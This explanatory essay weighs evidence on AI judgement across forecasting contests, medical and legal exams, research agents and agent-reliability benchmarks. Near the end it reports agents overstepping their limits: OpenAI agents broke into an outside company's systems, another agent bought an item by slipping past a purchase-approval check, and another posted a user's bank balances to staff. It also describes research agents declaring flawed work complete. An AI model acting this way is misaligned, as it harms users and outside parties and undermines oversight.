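The Financial Times ran a harder test, according to Good Judgment's summary. It compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, and tried to prevent the system from using later information. The system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment points out that before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were 100 per cent sure of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one success is weak evidence. If the market's probability was 92 per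 cent, its squared error was only 0.0064, so being certain improved the superforecasters' score very little. Only a long series of such decisions could show whether their certainty reflected good judgement or overconfidence.

### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids several of these problems by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, it compared ten professional forecasters with AI forecasting programs, or bots, on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and did the same for the ten bots that had done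 best on other questions.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score for each season. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
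| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Professionals led AI systems by a large margin in the Metaculus contests up to mid-2025, but not in those held in 2026. Good Judgment nevertheless cited Metaculus in July 2026 as evidence that professionals lead "by a large margin". The 95 per cent interval for the spring score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals may still have been somewhat better, but even the lower end is far above −20.

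In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Averaging the bots' forecasts seems to have helped, up to a point. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. But when Wilson averaged the forecasts of all 274 bots that entered in summer, the score was −12.08, because many of them were poor forecasters.

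GreeneiBot2, which won in spring, ran several news and web searches for each question and combined several forecasts. Metaculus surveyed the bots' developers, and the ten best-placed respondents from outside the company had all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. The result therefore applies to a language model with search tools and a developer who has worked out how to use them. A user who types the same question into a chatbot may get a worse forecast.

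AI systems have also done well against a larger and more mixed group of people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship. Forecasts earned more points the closer they were to the eventual answer and the longer they stayed close.

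Some entrants give their systems unusual information. Mantic, a British startup, supplies paywalled data, and another company, Preseen, is trying to score news pundits by their past accuracy. But the winner, a Texan named Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, so expensive data evidently wasn't essential.

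The people in the cup were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and luck can greatly affect the result of a single contest. Many human forecasters also use AI for research, so the cup partly compared AI systems with AI-assisted people. Still, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, the company whose system came fifth, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Most people can't spend $10,000 or a week on a question about the future, so without AI they would rely on their own guess.

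### Is good forecasting good judgement?

A forecaster who works with Preseen suggests that AI systems can match people at forecasting without matching their judgement. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that AI's judgement is "generally worse than ours", because language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. But he now thinks this sense matters less in forecasting than he once did. People often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one forecasting question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

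This fits the older evidence on formulas. Meehl's formulas beat clinicians by using a few clues consistently, even though they included nothing about what it is like to be a patient. An AI forecaster can collect many more clues, including ones that a person wouldn't have time to find. Kahneman takes judgement to mean producing an accurate estimate, but requires that a human mind do it. If we drop that requirement, the best systems now have about as much judgement as professionals on questions settled within a few months. If judgement instead means a feel for situations that comes from experience, their scores don't show that they have any.

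The success also may not extend to other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes several that researchers have barely tested. One is the conditional forecast, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won the next election. About a year before the article appeared, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at FRI believed the systems were still worse at them than the best superforecasters, but weren't willing to guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person.

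Causal forecasts are even harder. Suppose voters tend to turn against the government in a bad economy, and the economy then stays bad for another year. A forecaster could correctly predict that a bad economy will follow an opposition victory, even though the opposition didn't cause it. FRI is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that, unlike a real election, lets researchers return to a saved position, change one thing and play on.

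Forecasts about AI itself have also gone badly. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast among the failures and notes that both people and machines have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Perhaps they rely too much on how often similar events happened in the past. But forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together, so several failures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be.

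AI forecasts of events years ahead are almost untested, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an edge at that range.

### Diagnosis and treatment

The doctor with the 84-year-old patient needs causal forecasts of how a blood thinner would change the woman's chances of a stroke and of a bleed. Records of past patients could mislead her. If doctors mostly prescribe the drug to sturdier patients, those patients may bleed less than the frail ones who don't take it, even though the drug causes bleeding. A system trained to predict what usually happens to similar patients could therefore forecast accurately but still give bad advice about whether to prescribe the drug.

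Diagnosis is closer to an ordinary forecasting question. The patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a test or the passage of time may reveal which. AI systems have had some impressive results, including the Google system that outperformed doctors who had more information. But someone still had to take the patient history it worked from. Language models have done worse at listing the possible diagnoses when information is missing, as it usually is at the start of an appointment. No one will order the test that would reveal a heart problem unless someone first considers that it might be causing a patient's falls.

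Script concordance tests, which measure how a new fact changes a judgement, come closer to the decision about treatment. If the overconfidence reported in language models on these tests is real, it could change how a patient is treated. In an invented example, a blood thinner would prevent 5 strokes in every 100 patients like this woman and cause 2 serious bleeds. The doctor then learns about the blow to her head, which raises the number of expected bleeds to 3. If a stroke and a bleed are equally bad, the drug is still worth taking, but a model that overreacts and raises the number to 6 would advise against it.

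But if the woman considers a bleed twice as bad as a stroke, the 3 bleeds count as 6 strokes and she should refuse the drug. A model that treated bleeds and strokes as equally bad but overestimated the number of bleeds would give her the right advice by accident. A researcher who scored only the final recommendation would miss both mistakes.

Studies of treatment are also harder to interpret because they often measure agreement with a panel. Models agreed with a panel on 54 to 64 per cent of difficult breast cancer cases, but to judge that figure we would need to know how often a second panel would have agreed with the first. The models would look like ordinary specialists if the second panel agreed in 60 per cent of cases, and much worse if it agreed in 90 per cent. The case for AI systems is weaker for treatment than for diagnosis, partly because they may be worse at it and partly because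 researchers have less to check them against.

### A ruling that failed

Legal exams test knowledge of the rules separately from the ability to apply them. Karp and colleagues tested three models on the exam used to select members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Human candidates must be fully qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience in public procurement and civil law. They take a multiple-choice test and have two hours to write a ruling on an invented case.

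GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, took the exam in 2025. They did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions, but none of them passed the written part. Karp and colleagues describe invented content, wrong citations of the law and weak arguments.

The researchers had given the models a lot of help with the written part. They divided the work into a formal check and a decision on the merits. In the formal check, the model extracted facts such as the date of the appeal and the fee paid. An ordinary program then calculated the deadline and produced the appropriate sentences from templates. If the case didn't mention whether a document was attached, the system assumed that it was. This left the models with the harder task of deciding whether each complaint was justified, given the facts and the law, which is judgement in Kant's sense.

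Poor results on one case don't show how often a model would fail, and another system built around the same models might have done better. Failing the exam also doesn't prove that the models were worse than the human candidates, some of whom presumably failed too. But Karp and colleagues cite a similar result from Brazil, where language models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam and then wrote incomplete or incoherent legal documents. According to early reports, GPT-4 beat the average candidate on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. More cautious scoring later put its performance nearer the 40th to 60th percentile.

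Karp and colleagues argue that the law requires answers that are "always correct", rather than correct on average. Human judges don't meet that standard either, as their disagreements over sentencing suggest. A court considering an AI system should compare the system's errors with those of its current judges, though it would still have good reason to reject a system that invents legal provisions.

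### Should a judge follow the law more strictly?

A machine might also differ from judges by applying the rules more strictly. Suppose an appeal arrives one day late because the company's lawyer was in hospital. The machine rejects all late appeals, including this one, but half the judges in the same court would accept it. Whether the machine has shown better judgement depends partly on what the law allows. If the statute permits exceptions for good reasons, the machine has failed to recognise that this case qualifies, which is the failing Kant described. But the lenient judges would be putting sympathy ahead of the law if the statute permits no exceptions.

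Even then, many people would prefer the lenient judge. But the next appellant, with an equally good excuse, may get a strict one and lose. The machine would treat both appellants alike, and companies would know in advance not to rely on mercy. A legislature that wanted mercy could write an exception into the statute, though Kant's regress suggests that a case its drafters hadn't foreseen would soon arise. A study that found a machine more faithful to the law than judges would therefore not settle which decided better. It would also have to show what happened when applying the law faithfully produced a bad result, and whether the judges mostly had good reasons for departing from the law.

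### What does "landscaping" mean?

American judges often interpret a legal text by asking how an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. In one case, a contractor's insurance covered only landscaping, and the question was whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom consulted language models, reasoning that they had learned from an enormous range of ordinary writing and so could help show how people use the word.

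*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, the policy covers "accessories" and an accident damages a satnav that was in the car. In an earlier study, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States had given their opinions on the disputes, and could answer yes, no or "can't decide". The researchers put the same disputes to GPT-4 and 14 models with published weights.

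Purushothama and colleagues worded each question in nine ways. One version asked whether the contractor was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed this to "no or yes". Others asked whether he was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed with a statement that he was. A consistent reader who thinks he is covered should say yes to the first question and no to the negative one. Slight changes of wording could lead the models to completely different conclusions, and the models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's. The researchers warn that a party to a dispute could exploit this, for instance by trying several wordings and showing the court only the one that helped.

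The experiment gave the models little chance to reason before answering. The researchers usually ended the question with a cue for the final answer, then measured the probability that the next word would be yes or no. This produces a precise number for each wording, but GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models often work through a problem before they answer, which might make them more consistent. The people didn't have to answer all nine versions, so we can't tell how much the wording would have affected them.

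Purushothama and colleagues consider stability across wordings a necessary condition for using a model in this way. That seems too strict, given that judges now often consult their own intuition and a dictionary. Suppose that in each of many disputes 70 out of 100 ordinary speakers favour one reading. A judge with ordinary intuitions would choose the majority's reading in about 70 per cent of the disputes. A model that chose it in 80 per cent would be a better guide, even if a different wording sometimes changed its answer. A court could prevent manipulation by fixing the wording in advance. The 80 per cent figure is hypothetical, however, and the moderate correlations give little reason to expect it of the models in this study. A survey would measure more directly which reading ordinary speakers favour.

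### How current are these results?

The forecasting results come from recent systems, while most of the legal failures come from models that their developers have since replaced.

| Task | AI systems tested | Result against people | How far it applies now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting statistics over short periods | Systems of 2026, mostly with search tools | Many rank above superforecasters | Current for the AI systems, but the people forecast in 2024 |
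| Forecasting events over a few months | Teams of bots, mostly using GPT-5 models | Close to a tie with professionals | Current |
| Conditional forecasts | Systems of about 2025 | Probably still worse than the best people | Needs a new test |
| Diagnosis from a written history | Several, including Google's | Better than doctors in some studies | Depends on who collects the information |
| Reacting to new clinical facts | Language models of 2025 | Often worse than senior residents | Partly superseded |
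| Writing a legal ruling | GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Bielik | Failed a professional exam | Superseded |
| Predicting how people read a contract | GPT-4 and 14 open models | At best a moderate correlation | Superseded |

In less than a year, the bots went from clearly losing to professional forecasters to nearly tying with them, so a failure from 2025 is poor evidence about a model released in 2026, though this doesn't mean the newer model would succeed. The Polish examiners could test a newer model by giving it their next exam paper and marking its ruling without knowing who wrote it.

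## Can AI agents choose goals and recognise limits?

Forecasters and exam candidates answer questions that somebody else has chosen. A doctor who decides to spend a ten-minute appointment on a patient's falls instead of their blood thinner is using another kind of judgement, about which problem to address. An AI agent that works alone for hours needs this kind of judgement too, because it has to decide what is worth doing, when an approach has failed, and when to stop or ask for guidance. There is much less evidence about these decisions than about forecasts, partly because there is rarely a correct answer to check them against.

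### Anthropic's test of research choices

Anthropic concedes that its models still lag well behind people at choosing goals. In June 2026 it reported a test of a narrower skill, choosing the next step in an investigation. Its researchers had been using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, on problems such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It rated the model's suggestion better in 51 per cent of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

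Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. If we showed a chess player's 129 worst moves to an equally good player, she would usually suggest better ones, but so would the first player on another day. Anthropic didn't report what a second researcher would have suggested, so we can't tell whether a colleague would have scored more or less than 64 per cent.

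Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, and 30 out of 100 decisions are detours while the rest are strong, the model would have the better suggestion in about 33 of the 100:

0.30 × 64 + 0.70 × 20 ≈ 33

It would come out ahead overall only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours.

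The judge may also have been biased. AI graders may favour text that resembles their own, and this one had access to the outcome of the researcher's step. In the first set, that step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one. In the second set, the researcher's step had worked. A judge that relied only on these outcomes would prefer the model in the first set and the researcher in the second, which is roughly what happened.

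The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either figure alone, because selecting bad moments raises an old model's score as much as a new one's. But with 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A newer model may also write more persuasive suggestions without having better ideas. And the test was about how to pursue an investigation that a person had already chosen.

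### Research without a score

Agents can do very well at research when someone has defined success for them. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

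An agent with a score can tell whether its last change helped. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power to write a publishable paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

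The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that what it had failed to find did not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

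The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were flawed. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. For instance, a human expert and the AI reviewer each complained that one agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave fundamental objections about as much weight as minor ones. Neither agent started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

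So the models were better at recognising a bad paper than at acting on that knowledge. This conclusion is tentative because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared just as perceptive.

Kirgis and colleagues list several weaknesses in their own study, including its sample of only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The instructions required a paper and didn't let the agents report failure instead, which may have encouraged the paper about a negative result. Some of the researchers were also already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, so any bias they have runs in the opposite direction to Anthropic's.

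The study also has no human comparison group. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and a good doctoral student with six days might have produced a poor paper too. But a lack of time doesn't explain why the agents left so much of their budget unspent or kept polishing work that their own reviewer had rejected.

Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's own software, and it made the opposite mistake with money. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing the best one or writing it up. It did find real data to test its method on, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The two agents' other faults were similar, so they probably didn't come from one model or one set of tools.

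### What does it mean for Claude to lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes this work as driven by Claude, which could suggest that Claude chooses the direction.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated AI's role in its research on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. It also identifies the problem only at level 5, and Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude had reached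 that level. Claude could therefore lead all of the company's research in this sense without choosing what to research.

The figure is therefore compatible with the two rejected papers. Someone at Anthropic who asks Claude to make a training program faster has already decided that speed matters, can see whether the program got faster, and can step in if Claude persists with a bad idea. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to do most of this themselves.

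The measurement is also uncertain. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Even so, only a very large error could account for the whole increase from 1 to 26 per cent.

### Everyday errands

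*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 everyday tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million real requests. Each task comes with emails, calendars, receipts and chats, typically about 188 files, some of them out of date or contradictory. The best of the 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5 per cent of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol were about one percentage point behind.

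An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so attempts can fail for very different reasons. In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant for four people. An old web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it has a private party that evening. Another has a table available, but at its more distant branch. The guests also have dietary restrictions and a budget, and one of them must be back online by 8:45. Out of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Most of the failed attempts lacked only the names of the files behind the decision, which the user had asked for.

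That is a failure to follow an instruction, but the agents had handled the conflicting evidence well. Across the whole benchmark, Astra's pass rate rises to 70.5 per cent if we leave out the criteria about naming sources. Also leaving out the criteria about outdated information raises it to 74.7 per cent, but that exclusion seems harder to justify, because noticing that a record is out of date is part of judging what to do.

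Koc and colleagues also marked some criteria as matters of safety, meaning that the agent should avoid a harmful or forbidden step. Agents broke at least one of these in 15.7 per cent of all attempts, and Astra did so in 9.4 per cent. These are some of the criteria that agents failed most often in the tasks chosen for public release:

| What the agent had to do | Attempts that failed | Does saying nothing about it count as failing? |
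|---|---|---|
| Make sure someone collects a child from school | 79.5% | Yes |
| Avoid recommending a duplicate or incorrect payment | 40.3% | No |
| Ignore a train page saved for an earlier trip, and not keep a non-refundable seat at the cost of a school pickup | 33.9% | Yes |
| Offer a clinic no time that clashes with work or family duties | 16.2% | No |
| Keep an existing appointment until the clinic confirms the new one | 11.1% | Yes |

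Koc and colleagues point out that when an agent fails for not mentioning something, the criterion partly measures whether its answer is complete. For a parent, though, a plan that leaves out the child is a bad plan, whether the agent overlooked the pickup or considered and dismissed it. In Brian Cantwell Smith's example, the child left in charge could also say that nobody had mentioned what went wrong. The incorrect payments are a clearer failure because the agent recommended something harmful.

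Some of the recorded safety failures may be the grader's mistakes. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, also graded most of the tasks. When people checked a sample of its decisions on safety criteria, they agreed with 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. There are also no results for human assistants. The typical attempt took between one and three minutes, and a person handling 188 files that quickly would surely miss things too. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, notes that the researchers didn't test the models inside products such as Meta's Muse, so users of commercial assistants may see different results.

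### When should an agent ask?

An agent that isn't sure what its user wants can guess or ask. Let *p* be the probability that its guess is wrong, *H* the harm of acting on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of interrupting the user. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

*pH* > *c*

Suppose a question takes the user one minute to answer, and a wrong booking takes 50 minutes to undo. If the agent thinks there is more than a 2 per cent chance that it has misunderstood, it should ask. To follow this rule, it needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is calibration, and how much the mistake would matter to this user, which is judgement in Agrawal and colleagues' sense. An agent that is overconfident, or that treats a banking mistake as no more serious than a wrong lunch order, will ask too rarely.

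Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes some agents that should have asked before acting. Shane Mac, who runs a startup, had one agent with access to his bank accounts and another connected to his company's Slack, and his account balances ended up in a message to his staff. He wrote that his agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly" by confusing chat groups with similar names. A person could make the same mistake, but most people would double-check before posting someone's bank balance.

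Annica Benning's agent normally sends her a link to approve credit card purchases. But the agent bought her a bikini without approval, apparently because she was paying with store credit, which the approval system didn't cover. Kant would have recognised the problem. The rule was meant to stop anyone spending Benning's money without her consent, and anyone who understood that would have applied it to store credit too. But the approval link may come from an ordinary program that runs only when a card is used. In that case, the designers left a gap in the rule and the agent failed to detect it.

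The same agent booked a dinner for an evening when she had other plans, even though it had that information. Benning says it works perfectly 90 per cent of the time. We can't estimate from these anecdotes how often agents fail to ask, because newspapers seldom report the errands that go well.

Exceptions are difficult even if the instructions are clear. In *AI Agents Still Need Human Judgment*, Melody Smith (2026) gives the example of a customer who requests a refund after the deadline but had been promised one by an employee. An agent can easily look up the policy, but it also has to find the promise and decide whether the company should honour it. Smith recommends that companies decide in advance when an agent must stop for human review. This helps with exceptions that someone foresaw. The agent has to recognise any others on its own, which raises Kant's regress again.

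Companies can also arrange for people to step in when an AI agent fails. Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, reports that Meta tested having human callers take over phone calls that its Muse agent couldn't complete. The people reportedly succeeded in 95 to 98 per cent of tests, more often than AI alone. Poor judgement explains only part of such a difference. One insurance company repeatedly hung up when it realised the caller was a machine, which better judgement would not have prevented.

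An agent also needs to respect limits it could easily exceed. During 2026, agents from several AI laboratories went beyond what people had authorised. In one case, which Ghaffary mentions, OpenAI agents broke into an outside company's systems. Poor judgement of this kind is more dangerous when the agent is more skilled.

### A gap in kind, or a lag?

Anthropic describes two ways to interpret its models' weakness at choosing goals. More data and computing power may not be able to supply the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would require a new idea. Or that judgement may be like the ability to explain why a joke is funny, which models lacked for a while and then learned.

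A lasting gap is plausible because developers can train a model on millions of problems that a program can mark, such as writing code that runs, but no program can mark the choice of a research question. People may need years to find out whether the question was a good one. Kahneman and Klein would predict that such slow and unclear feedback leads to poor intuition in people as well as machines. The contrast between the experiment with a score and the one without fits this explanation.

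But the same explanation suggests that the gap might close if AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then train agents on the reviewers' verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, although the two bad papers in their study can't show whether the reviewers are good enough.

The agents' failures seem more like human ones than the phrase "a gap in kind" implies. The agents settled on an idea too early, defended it against criticism and misjudged how much time they had, as people also do. Anthropic found 129 detours by its own researchers in three months of sessions. Such mistakes are evidence of poor judgement, but they don't show that the agents are incapable of judgement.

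Models also did better when they reasoned more. In ShellBench, 11 of the 12 models scored higher at their highest level of reasoning effort than at their lowest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8 to 48.9 per cent. When Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, they judged its papers too poor to send to the reviewers. These results are evidence against a fixed barrier to better performance, though the three leading models in ShellBench gained only three or four points from the extra effort.

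Experts have also underestimated agents before. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before the experiment, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors they couldn't resolve. The agents resolved all but one of the errors. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model decided what counted as success.

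Agents' weakness at changing course within a task therefore seems better interpreted as a lag that is shrinking. The evidence on how well they choose tasks is much thinner. Nearly all the figures that have risen so quickly measure progress towards goals that people set, so a model could become excellent at everything Anthropic measures and still pick trivial problems. Nobody has published a series of results on how well successive models choose goals.

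Anthropic argues that research would speed up even if its models never acquired good taste, because people could spend their time setting directions and leave the rest to agents. Each researcher would then direct far more work, so a badly chosen goal would waste more of it. Nobody seems to have measured how often senior researchers choose badly, so we don't know how good the human judgement is that the models fail to match.

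## How consistent and predictable are AI systems?

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 per cent of its attempts at everyday errands. A user who asks it to book a restaurant also needs to know whether it would succeed at the same errand every time and whether it would give any warning before it failed. Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in both respects.

Suppose Agent A and Agent B repeatedly attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight and always fails the other two. Agent B has an 80 per cent chance of solving any task on any attempt. To compare them, let *p* be the share of attempts at one task that succeed. The outcome consistency for that task is

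(2*p* − 1)²

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over the ten tasks, the score is 1 for Agent A and 0.6², or 0.36, for Agent B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Tasks solved five times running | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 80% | Over 99.9% |

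Agent A's user soon learns which two tasks to do without it, while Agent B's user can't fully rely on it for any task. But Agent B is better for someone who can easily check the results, because it will solve almost every task within five attempts. If the tasks are yes-or-no questions, the majority answer from five attempts will be right 94 per cent of the time, even if nobody checks the results. Repetition reduces Agent B's errors for the same reason that averaging reduces noise, but Agent A's failures are more like bias, which repetition doesn't reduce. A majority vote is little help with refunds or bookings, because the agent has already acted by the end of its first attempt.

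AI companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that, in a test of financial and policy analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If the model resembles Agent A, its average accuracy could be as low as 62.5 per cent. If it resembles Agent B, with the same chance of answering each question correctly, its average would be about 91 per cent, because 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.625.

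### Fifteen models, five attempts each

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure such differences. It borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, and divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A robust system copes with changed conditions, such as a broken tool or a reworded request. A predictable system gives confidence estimates that help users anticipate failure. A safe system, in the paper's narrow sense, breaks few rules and does little harm when it breaks one.

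The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require searching the web, reading files and combining several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Faulty tasks distort measures of confidence as well as accuracy, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

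Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and gave tools a 20 per cent chance of failing. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check the transcripts for broken rules.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores. For every measure in this table, 1 is the best possible result.

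| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest and highest of the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated attempts | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| | Similar use of time and money | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82 to 1.00 |
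| | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| | Higher confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| | Both together (1 minus the Brier score) | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39 to 0.88 |

The overall reliability score, which averages the first three dimensions, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17 to 80 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate in the airline test and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

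The contrast is partly due to the scales. An agent that failed every task would have an accuracy of 0 but a perfect outcome consistency of 1. The least accurate of the 15 agents had an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of ten others, presumably because it failed most tasks every time. Reliability therefore starts high and has less room to rise.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan admit in *New Paper*, their account of an earlier draft, that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If it had kept improving at the rate it was then, agents would have become perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think that going from 90 to 99 per cent is about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. Two years of data aren't enough to show whether they are right.

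### Why repeated attempts differ

Five attempts at a task can produce only three consistency scores: 1 if all the outcomes match, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent would get the top score of 0.87 if its outcomes all matched on about 80 per cent of tasks and one differed on each of the rest. It would get the bottom score of 0.55 if one outcome differed on about 70 per cent of tasks and all matched on the rest. With only five attempts, agents also look slightly more consistent than they are, because outcomes sometimes match by luck. Agent B, whose true score is 0.36, would score about 0.49 on average.

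A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could, so the model would always choose the most likely token. Some variation remained because a server's rounding errors depend on what else it is processing, and one changed word early in a long task can lead to a different plan. An agent that works best at a higher temperature might be less consistent than these scores suggest.

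But users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so these models ran at their default settings. Several of the newest models are reasoning models. If their defaults allow more randomness, that randomness may have hidden some improvement in consistency.

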